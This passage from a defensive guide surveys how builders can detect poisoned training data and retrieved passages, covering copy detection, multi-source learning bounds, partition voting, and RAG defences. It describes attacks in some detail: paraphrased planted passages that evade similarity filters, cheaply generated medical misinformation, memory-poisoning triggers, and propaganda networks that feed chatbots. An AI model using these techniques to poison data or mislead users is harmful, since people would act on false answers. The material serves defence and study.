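The method also mistakes popular errors for copying. Independent sources may all repeat an outdated address or a common misspelling, which breaks the assumption that wrong answers are spread evenly over many possibilities. Dong and colleagues offer a version that gives less weight to frequent errors. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that sources may copy through intermediaries or from a common original, which a method designed to detect direct copying may misclassify. In Dong and colleagues' simulations, though, indirect copying hardly affected the final answers.

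Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem because they can avoid sharing mistakes. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of attackers trying to plant a false value among 25 other sources, only five of which were independent. Even 1,000 attackers couldn't change one value if they copied everything from a single member of the group. But six succeeded when they copied only half their other values and made up the rest. Four succeeded when they copied 80% of the values from a source that was otherwise completely accurate. Planting five false values took more than 700 of these accurate attackers. The method is weakest against attackers who want to change only one value and report the others accurately.

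### Recognising copies from their wording

When there are too few shared facts, a builder can compare the texts. The detector built by Metales and colleagues breaks each article into overlapping five-word sequences and links two articles if they share enough of them. It caught 92% of agency stories that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the credit and cutting the end. When three language models each paraphrased 200 articles, it caught none of the 600 rewrites.

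Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested whether such disguises help an attacker. For each question, they wrote six passages supporting the same wrong answer, either as near-identical copies or in varied wording. They then tried to detect each group with two filters. One measures word overlap, and the other measures similarity of meaning by converting passages into lists of numbers and comparing them.

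| Filter and threshold | Plain copies caught | Varied passages caught | Genuine pairs wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap, 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Meaning, 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Meaning, 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Meaning, 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The 0% result is partly built into the test, since no two varied passages in a group overlapped by more than 0.60. But language models can easily produce such passages, so the result is still a reason for concern. The meaning-based filter works better, but it also flags some genuine passages that are similar because they cover the same topic. Its 1.8% false-alarm rate is per pair, so the risk is higher for a whole set of passages. Ten genuine passages on one topic form 45 pairs, and if the errors were independent, about 56% of such sets would contain at least one false alarm.

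Varied wording also made the attack itself more effective. Lee and Kim gave a language model ten passages for each of 500 questions: the six planted ones, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were plain copies and 22.8% when their wording varied. With plain copies, the model often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer, so it was still right only 16.4% of the time, compared with 19.2% with varied passages. Six out of ten is a high share of planted passages, and Lee and Kim made this comparison with only one model.

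A better sign of independence may be new information. Reporters who do their own work usually find names and places that earlier reports lack, while rewrites mostly repeat the old ones. Metales and colleagues measured what share of the people, places and organisations named in a report were missing from an earlier, similar one. This measure separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it identified only 17% of the ordinary articles that came from a shared source. An attacker can also add invented names to make a rewrite look independent.

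Bara proved that a method that sees only the reports can't always tell copying from independent agreement. For example, three identical temperature readings could come from three thermometers or from one reading that two people copied. In an experiment with a tool that groups similar reports, changing the wording shifted the number of groups by 1.4 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying documents shifted it by 0.04, which was indistinguishable from zero.

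### Asking a language model to judge

Language models often treat copies as confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people. The small model Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims when given one report and 71% when given three identical reports from different outlets. Phi4, a larger model, accepted 21% and 90%. A note saying that all three were reprints of one agency story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims without the note and none with it, but still accepted 36% when the reprints were worded differently.

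In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) found a similar weakness on contested questions. In all four models tested, paraphrases of a single opposing document changed answers more often than separate documents did, by 6 to 12 percentage points. The effect was weaker when the models also saw evidence for the other side. A capable model can use information about where reports came from, but the builder has to supply it.

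### A checklist for calling two sources independent

Zhao and colleagues instruct their AI judges to trace each source's evidence to its origin instead of counting websites. The checklist below starts from that rule and adds checks for deliberate deception. A builder should count two sources as one unless they pass every step.

1. Trace each source's support for the specific claim back to whoever witnessed, measured or calculated it. If both trails end at the same press release, agency story, dataset or interview, the sources are not independent. Two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses to the same event are.
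2. Set aside summaries such as "several outlets report". They add no evidence beyond whatever they summarise.
3. Check who owns and controls each source, including who can edit it. Two pages that the same person could alter count as one source.
4. Look for shared wording, identical quotations and oddly specific figures. A search tool such as *Infini-News* (2026), an index of 1.3 billion news articles, can help find where a quotation or statistic first appeared. Different wording is not evidence of independence.
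5. Compare what the two sources report on other subjects, and treat shared mistakes as a much stronger warning than shared truths.
6. Find out whether an AI model wrote or researched either of them. If both relied on AI models, even different ones, assume that they may share errors.
7. Look for something in each source that its author could not have got from the other, such as a new document or a named witness, and verify at least one such detail.
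8. If the trail runs out before reaching an origin, treat the sources as dependent.

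## Cross-checking sources when building a training set

A builder who knows which sources are independent can use them to limit the damage from a hostile one. The builder can compare individual claims, or compare whole sources to see whether a model would learn the same thing from each. Learning theory shows that comparing whole sources can work if the builder records which source each item came from.

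### Why more data doesn't repair a merged dataset

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives labelled items one at a time. With probability η, an attacker replaces the item with anything they like. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the learner's internal state. The learner can't reliably get its error rate down to ε if

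η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

and *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that this holds for any number of items. Equivalently, the lowest error rate the learner can count on is η / (1 − η), or about 11% if the attacker supplies 10% of the items.

Suppose that 11.1% of genuine X-rays show a certain fracture, and the learner can discover its correct label only from examples. In a training set of 1,000 items, 900 are genuine, and about 100 of those show the fracture with the correct label. The attacker supplies the other 100 items, which all show the same fracture with the wrong label. The learner then sees about as many wrong labels as correct ones and can only guess. Even a million times as much data wouldn't help if the attacker still supplied a tenth of it, because the labels would still be evenly split.

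Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) considered an attacker who sees the whole dataset before choosing which items to alter. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) summarises the 2002 result as follows: if the attacker alters a share α of the items, no learner has a better than even chance of getting its error rate below 2α. In the X-ray example, the fracture could now appear in 200 of the 1,000 items. If the attacker relabels 100 of those, half the fracture items have the right label and half have the wrong one, so altering 10% of the dataset makes the correct label unclear for 20% of it.

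*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares these two attackers. With unlimited computing, a learner can keep the damage from either roughly in proportion to the corrupted share. For learners that run in a practical amount of time, Blanc and colleagues constructed artificial problems in which the power to choose items makes the attacker stronger by an arbitrarily large factor, assuming that standard cryptography is secure. The factor is only about two for learners that ignore contradictory examples (the same item with opposite labels). But ignoring them discards useful evidence, because at least one of the two examples must be false.

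### What changes when the sources stay separate

Konstantinov and colleagues studied learning from N sources with m items each, where an attacker controls a share α of the sources and can replace everything in them. If α is below one half, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best possible error rate, given enough items per source.

The learner first measures how far apart each pair of sources is:

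d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h of | error of h on Sᵢ − error of h on Sⱼ |

Here h ranges over every model that training could produce. The learner keeps a source if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the sources it kept. Since fewer than half are hostile, every kept source is close to at least one honest source. A hostile source that passes this test can't do much harm, because its data affects training in nearly the same way as an honest source's data. The learner doesn't need the number of hostile sources as an input.

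Excess error is the amount by which the model's error rate exceeds that of the best possible model of its type. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is at most about

1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

The first term is the usual error from limited data, calculated from the honest items only. The second is the error added by the hostile sources, which depends on the size of each source, not on how many there are.

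With 10 sources of 10,000 items each, 2 of them hostile, the first term is 1/√80,000, or 0.0035, and the second is 0.2/√10,000, or 0.0020, for a total of 0.0055. A single honest source would give 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so pooling the data seems to help even with two hostile sources.

However, the constants matter at this scale. With the ones in the proof and 95% confidence, the guarantee for the ten sources is an excess error of about 10 percentage points, plus an allowance for the complexity of the model. The same formula gives about 9 points for one honest source, so pooling has no guaranteed advantage in this example. The short formula is still useful for comparing designs, as in this table:

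| Sources | Items in each | Hostile sources | First term × 1,000 | Second term × 1,000 | Total × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 | 3.54 | 2.00 | 5.54 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 20 | 3.54 | 6.32 | 9.86 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20 | 1.12 | 2.00 | 3.12 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 2 | 1.12 | 0.63 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.20 | 1.21 |

Splitting the same 100,000 items among 100 small sources makes the result worse. Two honest sources of 1,000 items differ more by chance than two of 10,000, so a hostile source can distort its data more without standing out. Adding more sources of the same size reduces the first term but leaves the second at 2.00 if a fifth of the new ones are hostile too. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no learner can entirely avoid this kind of error. However many sources there are, an attacker can have a better than 5% chance of causing an error above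 α/(8m). More sources help if the attacker can't add hostile ones in proportion, as the last row shows, but an attacker who can set up websites cheaply can.

Merging the sources removes this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that if a learner pools all the data and ignores its sources, the attacker can have a better than 5% chance of pushing the error above α/(8(1 − α)), where α is the fraction of sources that are hostile. With 2 hostile sources out of 10, that threshold is 3.1%, and more data doesn't reduce it. The attack is more effective only because the learner can no longer tell that all the suspicious labels came from the same two sources. A builder should therefore record each item's source in the dataset, even if nobody has a use for it yet.

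### When honest sources disagree

These guarantees assume that all honest sources draw their items from the same distribution and so differ only by chance. That assumption is reasonable for ten contractors labelling random batches from the same set of photographs, but not for a medical textbook, a patients' forum and a news site.

Konstantinov and colleagues cite Qiao (2018), who studied sources that cover different kinds of item but would label any given item the same way. Qiao showed that a learner can still find a good model for each source but can't reliably find one model that suits them all. Konstantinov and colleagues also cite Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019), who showed that when sources differ, an attacker can raise the probability of any chosen fault in the model by an amount at least proportional to the share of sources they control.

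A builder with varied sources has to decide how much difference between them to tolerate. A strict limit would discard an honest source on rare diseases because nothing else resembles it, while a loose one could let a hostile source go undetected. Comparing only sources of the same type, such as one medical encyclopedia with another, makes it more realistic to assume that honest sources are similar, but leaves fewer sources to compare. Konstantinov and colleagues also ignore how much computation is needed, and finding the largest disagreement over every possible large neural network isn't practical.

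The theorem limits only the average error, so it offers little protection against backdoors, which barely affect the average.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Partition voting gives a guarantee for each answer, including answers to inputs that contain a trigger. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into many separate parts, trained one model on each part and returned the answer that got the most votes. A hash function assigns each item to a part using only the item itself, so an attacker who adds one item can't move the others. Training also has to be repeatable, with the items in a fixed order, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model.

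Each added item goes into one part and can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the number of poisoned items that the vote can withstand is at least

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 32 of 50 models call a picture a frog, 12 call it a bird and 6 give other answers. Nine poisoned items could at most make it 23 to 21, and the tenth could produce a tie. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because the original disappears from one part and the new version may appear in another.

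This table shows how many items could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Items withstood | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (60,000 pictures) | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| Traffic signs (39,209 pictures) | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
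| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.90% |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 pictures) | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | None | 44.52% |

An ordinary network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets well over 90% right, so a guarantee against nine items lowers accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Using more models allows a larger gap in the vote, but each model learns from fewer pictures. With 50 models, each trains on about 1,000 pictures and is right 56.39% of the time by itself, compared with about 50 pictures and 23.20% with 1,000 models.

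Nine items is also far fewer than the 500 that clean-label attackers typically added to the same dataset. But the certificate covers the worst possible attack, so the vote may withstand many more items from a real attacker.

The method also covers backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool models trained without any poison, an assumption that *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The certificate shows only that poison wouldn't change the answer, not that the answer is correct. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) makes this criticism of earlier certificates and offers a method that guarantees correctness under further assumptions.

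### Getting more out of partition voting

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a version of partition voting that uses each item in several models, in a pattern chosen to strengthen the guarantee. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the best learner needs n clean items to answer a question, a dataset of N items can withstand only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it would be to find learners that need less data.

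Levine and Feizi did this for attackers who can only change labels. The pictures are then trustworthy, so all the models can share features learned from the whole unlabelled dataset. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 such models withstood 392 changed labels with an accuracy of 89.02%.

The most recent work suggests that splitting the data so finely can be a mistake. Levine and Feizi assume that one changed label is always enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many changes each model would take, then find the fewest changes an attacker would need to overturn the ensemble's vote.

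In one CIFAR-10 test, a vote among 10 models withstood a median of 219 changed labels, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same type. For handwritten digits, 12 models withstood 356 and 1,200 models withstood 82. On a smaller task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7, a single model still had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% against a number of changes that reduced the best vote's certified accuracy to zero. When a model trains on plenty of data, the correct labels can outweigh a few wrong ones, and splitting the data weakens this effect.

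These gains apply only to changed labels, so they don't help against added items or clean-label poison. The calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Levine and Feizi had a higher result than 219, reaching 392 with a different type of model.

Data that is scarce or linked is harder to split. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that in networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another, dividing the labels among 100 models reduced accuracy to just over 20%. A new method restored it to between 70% and 80%. When an attacker could poison both labels and links, the data supported only about 10 models, and there was hardly any usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

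The drawbacks would be much greater for a language model. Voting can withstand at most half as many poisoned documents as there are models, so protecting against 250 would take at least 500 models in near-perfect agreement. Each would learn from only 0.2% of the data, and the system would have to run all 500 for every answer. Voting is also hard to apply to a chatbot, because two models can give the same correct answer in different words.

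A builder with good records could split the data by source instead of by hash. The proof holds for any fixed rule that depends only on the item, and the source can be part of the item's record. An attacker who controls one website could then change only one vote, however many pages they publish there. The models would disagree more, since each would be trained only on what its own source covers. The guarantee would also fail if the attacker could forge the record or control many sources.

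### A small amount of medical misinformation

Builders can also cross-check training data against a reference source they already trust. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular public training set, and then tested this approach. They chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot reports that about 4.5% of the documents in The Pile mention at least one.

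The researchers had GPT-3.5 write articles that contradicted accepted medical advice. They produced 150,000 articles in a day, and 50,000 of them cost less than $100. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on data in which the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the tokens. Human reviewers found more harmful statements in the models' output, both about the targeted topics and about other medical subjects.

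They then looked for the smallest amount of poison that had an effect, using 4-billion-parameter models and false articles about vaccines. In *Poison the AI Well*, Tangermann quotes their finding that replacing a million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the whole dataset, which may not be true when the attack aims to teach the model a false belief.

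The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. The benchmarks used exam-style multiple-choice questions on thousands of subjects, so few would have touched on the poisoned topics. Models this small also tend to score close to chance on medical exams, which leaves little room for a drop. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes from this experiment that benchmarks can't serve as a primary safety signal.

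Alber and colleagues then tried three common remedies. They told the model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant abstracts from the medical database PubMed, and fine-tuned it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. But the models hadn't been trained to follow instructions or make good use of supplied documents, so the first two remedies might work better on a finished assistant.

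### Checking statements against a knowledge graph

Comparing the model's statements with a knowledge graph worked better. A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each made up of two concepts and the relationship between them, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". GPT-4 first broke each passage into statements of this form. Software then searched the graph for the closest matching concepts and checked whether the graph contained the same relationship between them. The graph held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 relationships, which other researchers had extracted automatically from medical papers.

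The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives its accuracy as 78.1%. Together, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the method wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Because most passages were harmful, the first two figures are less impressive than they look. The method's F1 score was 85.7%, compared with 83% for flagging every passage.

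In ordinary use, harmful passages would be much rarer. If 10 of 1,000 passages were harmful, the method would catch about 9 and wrongly flag about 560 of the other 990, so using it to filter training data would discard more than half of the sound medical text.

Many of these false alarms probably come from gaps in the graph, since the method treats any relationship missing from it as false. Larger medical databases don't necessarily solve this. Alber and colleagues couldn't find a path from "appendicitis" to "appendectomy", the operation that treats it, in the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies. In their tests, that database covered only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships.

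Some statements don't fit into a graph. The graph mostly lists relationships that hold, so the researchers had to add a step to handle negative sentences such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". A relationship between two concepts also leaves out doses, exceptions and the type of patient. A false claim that a real treatment is safe at ten times the normal dose could therefore match the graph.

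References also go out of date. *HealthContradict* points out that medical knowledge changes quickly, especially in a crisis, and that real sources can contradict one another about the same claim. A filter based on an outdated reference would reject new discoveries along with misinformation, and would accept outdated treatments that the reference still contains.

Attackers could also target the reference used for cross-checking. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigated whether malicious generated text could corrupt a knowledge graph built from medical literature. If the builder trains on the same papers that supplied the graph, a planted paper could corrupt both the training data and the graph used to check it. The builder should therefore apply the tests of independence to the reference as well.

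### Cross-checking claims in a web corpus

For most subjects, no suitable reference exists, so the builder has to compare web pages with one another. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many similar sites instead of one. They compare this to reaching agreement in a blockchain, which also has to work when some participants are dishonest.

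They leave the details to future work because the right rule depends on how training uses the data. One difficulty is that 20 sites with the same picture and caption have usually copied a single original, while a legitimate photograph that appears on only one site would fail the test. The builder would also have to count the copies before deleting duplicates.

Comparing claims instead of exact copies avoids some of this. The builder could first group websites under common control and count each group as one source. A language model could then extract factual claims from each document and match claims that mean the same thing in different words. For each claim, the builder could count how many independent sources support it and how many contradict it.

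At $0.10 per million tokens, having a model read a 10-trillion-token dataset once would cost $1 million, before any matching. Checking only documents that mention medical topics like those Alber and colleagues chose, which appear in 4.5% of documents, would reduce this to about $45,000 if those documents are of average length. Other subjects worth checking are those where a false claim could do serious harm, such as drug doses, software security and election rules.

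The builder can narrow the job further by considering who can edit each source. Alber and colleagues sorted The Pile this way, classing PubMed, patents and court opinions as stable because someone checks what goes in, and web crawls, GitHub and discussion sites as vulnerable. They also classed Wikipedia as stable, but warned that vandalism of less popular articles may escape notice. A builder could check only the claims from vulnerable sources, using the stable sources as evidence.

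A claim that other sources contradict deserves more suspicion than one they don't mention. If five independent sources give one maximum dose for a drug and a forum post gives another, the builder has good reason to remove the post or send it to an expert. A claim that no other source mentions may be false, but it may also be original reporting or a detail about a small town. Removing every such claim would remove most of what makes a large web dataset useful.

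Cross-checking requires that fewer than half of the sources on each claim be hostile, so obscure subjects are the easiest to poison and the hardest to cross-check. A builder may have a million honest websites, but if only three discuss a particular drug, an attacker with four can outvote them.

Much poisoned data contains no checkable claim. Examples include gibberish after a trigger, altered pictures with correct captions, and number sequences that carry a hidden trait. Text written to favor one aircraft maker over another may contain only opinions. The declarations that planted a download command did state a false rule, but an attacker could post such declarations on many sites so that they appear to confirm one another.

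It isn't clear whether any developer cross-checks claims in this way across a whole web corpus. Alber and colleagues used their knowledge graph to check a model's output, not its training data. Developers who want to follow the NSA's advice to accept only widely repeated items largely have to work out the method themselves.

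## Cross-checking what a deployed system reads

A deployed system has only seconds to cross-check what it reads, whereas a builder can spend months cross-checking a training set. The system usually compares only the few passages its search returns, so an attacker can ignore the rest of the knowledge base and focus on getting text into those results.

### How a few planted passages become most of the evidence

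A retrieval system gives the model only the passages that best match the question, often five to 20. Three planted passages make up 0.0003% of a knowledge base of a million passages, but 60% of what the model reads if the system retrieves five passages and all three are among them.

The best-known early demonstration is PoisonedRAG, an attack from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question were enough to make GPT-4 give the attacker's answer 90% to 99% of the time. Attacks on other systems have succeeded less often. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He (2026) also planted five passages per question, in an assistant for UK building rules, and the attack succeeded on 22% of the questions. That figure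 excludes answers that gave both the correct value and the false one.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how often planted passages dominate the evidence. For each question, a language model wrote three passages that supported the same wrong answer in different words. The researchers added these to 50 candidates from a keyword search, and a second search program picked the best five. At least one planted passage reached the top five in 94.1% of cases, and all three did in 52.9%.

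Those rates are for attacks that have already got past the keyword search. When the planted passages also had to compete in that search, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases, but all three did in only 19.9%. When at least one got through, the model gave the attacker's answer almost as often as before, in 51.3% of cases compared with 57.6%.

An attacker may not need a majority of the passages. Li, Guo and Xu also kept the question and the honest evidence fixed and changed only the number of planted passages. The model gave the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time with none, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three, so most of the increase came from the first passage. The model was small, with 7 billion parameters, and often had little good evidence to counter the planted passage. Even without an attack, it answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly.

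Agents with long-term memory have the same weakness, because they look up old notes much as other systems look up documents. AgentPoison, another attack from 2024, plants entries that an agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used it to make a system refuse any question containing the trigger, which worked 99% of the time on one standard set of questions. The attacker needs to know what is stored and which search model the system uses. Simpler attacks that Zhang, Xin and colleagues tried on agents also worked.

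Cross-checking is less useful for an agent's memory than for web pages, because the agent wrote many of the notes itself. If it relies on a poisoned note in one task and records the result, it then has two notes that agree but come from the same source. A builder should store the original source with each note, so that the agent can count sources instead of notes.

### Planted pages and real chatbots

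The most disputed real case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. For cross-checking, they should therefore count as one source at most. Researchers who studied the network suggest in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* that it may exist to influence chatbots more than human readers, which they call "LLM grooming".

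NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that a Moscow-based network had spread. The chatbots repeated the stories 33% of the time, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). They rejected the stories 48% of the time and gave no answer 18% of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025).

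In August 2025, NewsGuard ran a broader test on false claims in the news. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* reports that chatbots repeated the claims 35% of the time, about twice the rate of a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, because most could now search the web. By these figures, the share of responses rejecting the false claim also rose, from about half to 65%.

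The same test showed how easily a network can get around a block list. Microsoft's Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda websites in March 2025, but then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media site. To block a source reliably, a builder has to identify everything its owner controls, not just its web addresses.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) disputes NewsGuard's interpretation. Its researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating each one from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used it to support the claim. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as false.

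The researchers argue that chatbots cite Pravda mainly because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Of the 34 answers that cited the network, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 were responses to questions the researchers had based on details found only in Pravda stories. None were responses to the three questions about claims that major news outlets had already debunked.

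The study is small, and its 416 answers are less informative than answers to 416 different questions would be. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the network had broadly changed chatbots' answers. It is weaker evidence that the network is harmless, because an attacker can look for a data void or create one by inventing an event. Lawfare describes how false stories spread across fringe sites until chatbots that search for the subject find little else. Data voids therefore explain how an attack on a retrieval system works more than they rule it out.

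Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested the effect of missing sources directly. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 62% of questions from a standard collection. Adding more passages with the correct answers reduced its success rate to 11%, and adding still more reduced it to 3%, because the correct passages took most of the places in the search results. But a newer attack, CorruptRAG-AK, still succeeded 20% of the time with the largest addition, and 44% of the time on another collection, so good coverage is only a partial defence.

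A single web page can be enough to mislead AI systems when nobody else has written about a subject, as a test from early 2026 showed. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes the journalist Thomas Germain, who spent 20 minutes writing a page on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. The championship it cited doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and AI search summaries were repeating the claim, as was ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, a day is too short for the page to have worked through training, so the systems must have found it by searching.

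Some answers included a caveat that the page might be a joke. According to Futurism, Germain then added a note that it was not satire, which seemed to remove the caveats. After journalists covered the experiment, ChatGPT had other sources to draw on, and Gizmodo found that it described the claim as coming mainly from a single misleading or humorous source. Harpreet Chatha, a search consultant quoted by Futurism, said a company can do the same by publishing a list of the best products in its field with its own brand at the top.

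Chatbots do better on false stories that other outlets have covered. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Chatbots corrected the false claim about three quarters of the time. They exposed users to unchallenged falsehoods less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. The questions differ from those in the 2025 audits, so the higher score doesn't prove that chatbots have improved.

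### Answering from each passage separately

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns five passages. Three give the correct year, 1932, and two planted ones give 1934. If the model reads all five together, a persuasive planted passage can affect how it interprets the others. RobustRAG, a defence that Xiang and colleagues published in 2024, prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. It then writes a final answer from the words that enough of the five answers share. Each planted passage can affect only one of the five answers, so 1932 still has a majority of three to two.

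Reducing answers to shared words loses information, especially when the answer should be several paragraphs long. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to decide which passages to trust:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, and the system drops passages that don't contain an answer.
2. A second model compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other.
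3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no contradictions between them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
4. The model reads the passages in that set together and writes the final answer.

In the bridge example, the largest set is the three passages that give 1932. Trying every possible set is practical for up to 20 passages, which can form about a million sets. For longer lists, the system draws small random groups of passages, favouring higher-ranked ones, and compares the groups' answers.

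Shen and colleagues tested both defences with ten passages, one of which contained a planted instruction. The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini. The first three columns give the percentage of short questions it answered correctly, and the last gives a quality score out of 100 for the biographies it wrote.

| Method | No attack | Planted passage ranked first | Planted passage ranked last | Biographies, no attack |
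| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no performance when there was no attack, but one planted passage in ten is an easy case. Shen and colleagues proved that the chance of choosing a planted passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth are planted and the second model rarely misjudges a contradiction. If the second model never misjudges one, the method works as long as planted passages are a minority. The model they used was about 91% accurate on ordinary pairs of sentences and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones.

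The tie-breaking rule assumes that attackers find it harder to reach the top of the search results than the bottom. This seems reasonable for popular searches, where search engines have fought manipulation for decades, but less so for a subject that only the attacker has written about.

### Weighting sources by their record

Equal votes give an unreliable website as much influence as a careful one. RA-RAG, the method in Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, first estimates how reliable each source is, by comparing its answers to a set of test questions with those of other sources. It starts by giving every source the same weight and takes a vote on each question. The reliability of source i is then

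wᵢ = answers from source i that match the vote / questions that source i answers

and its new weight is vᵢ = N wᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system votes again with the new weights and repeats the process until they settle. With nine sources, one that matches the vote 90% of the time gets a weight of 7.1, while one that matches it 10% of the time gets −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

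When a user asks a question, the system consults sources in order of reliability and stops once it has found four with relevant information. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the average number of model calls per question from 1,000 to fewer than nine, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

Hwang and colleagues simulated nine sources, one to seven of which were hostile and gave correct information only 10% of the time. Accuracy under an equal vote dropped sharply once more than four were hostile, while RA-RAG's stayed much higher. They also applied RA-RAG to real claims by two politicians and a social media account, comparing the claims with Google News. The method estimated that one politician's claims were true 17.5% of the time, close to the 16.5% that human fact-checkers found. For the account, which posted breaking news, it estimated 66.0% compared with an actual 73.8%, probably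 because few other outlets had covered the stories yet.

Like the copy detection of Dong and colleagues, this method is weak against a source that lies about only one subject. Hwang and colleagues mention the similar danger of someone hacking a reliable account. The method can also fail if hostile sources coordinate. The first vote gives every source equal weight, so a majority that always gives the same false answers would get high weights and make the honest sources look unreliable. The builder should therefore merge sources under common control before estimating anyone's reliability.

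### Comparing individual claims

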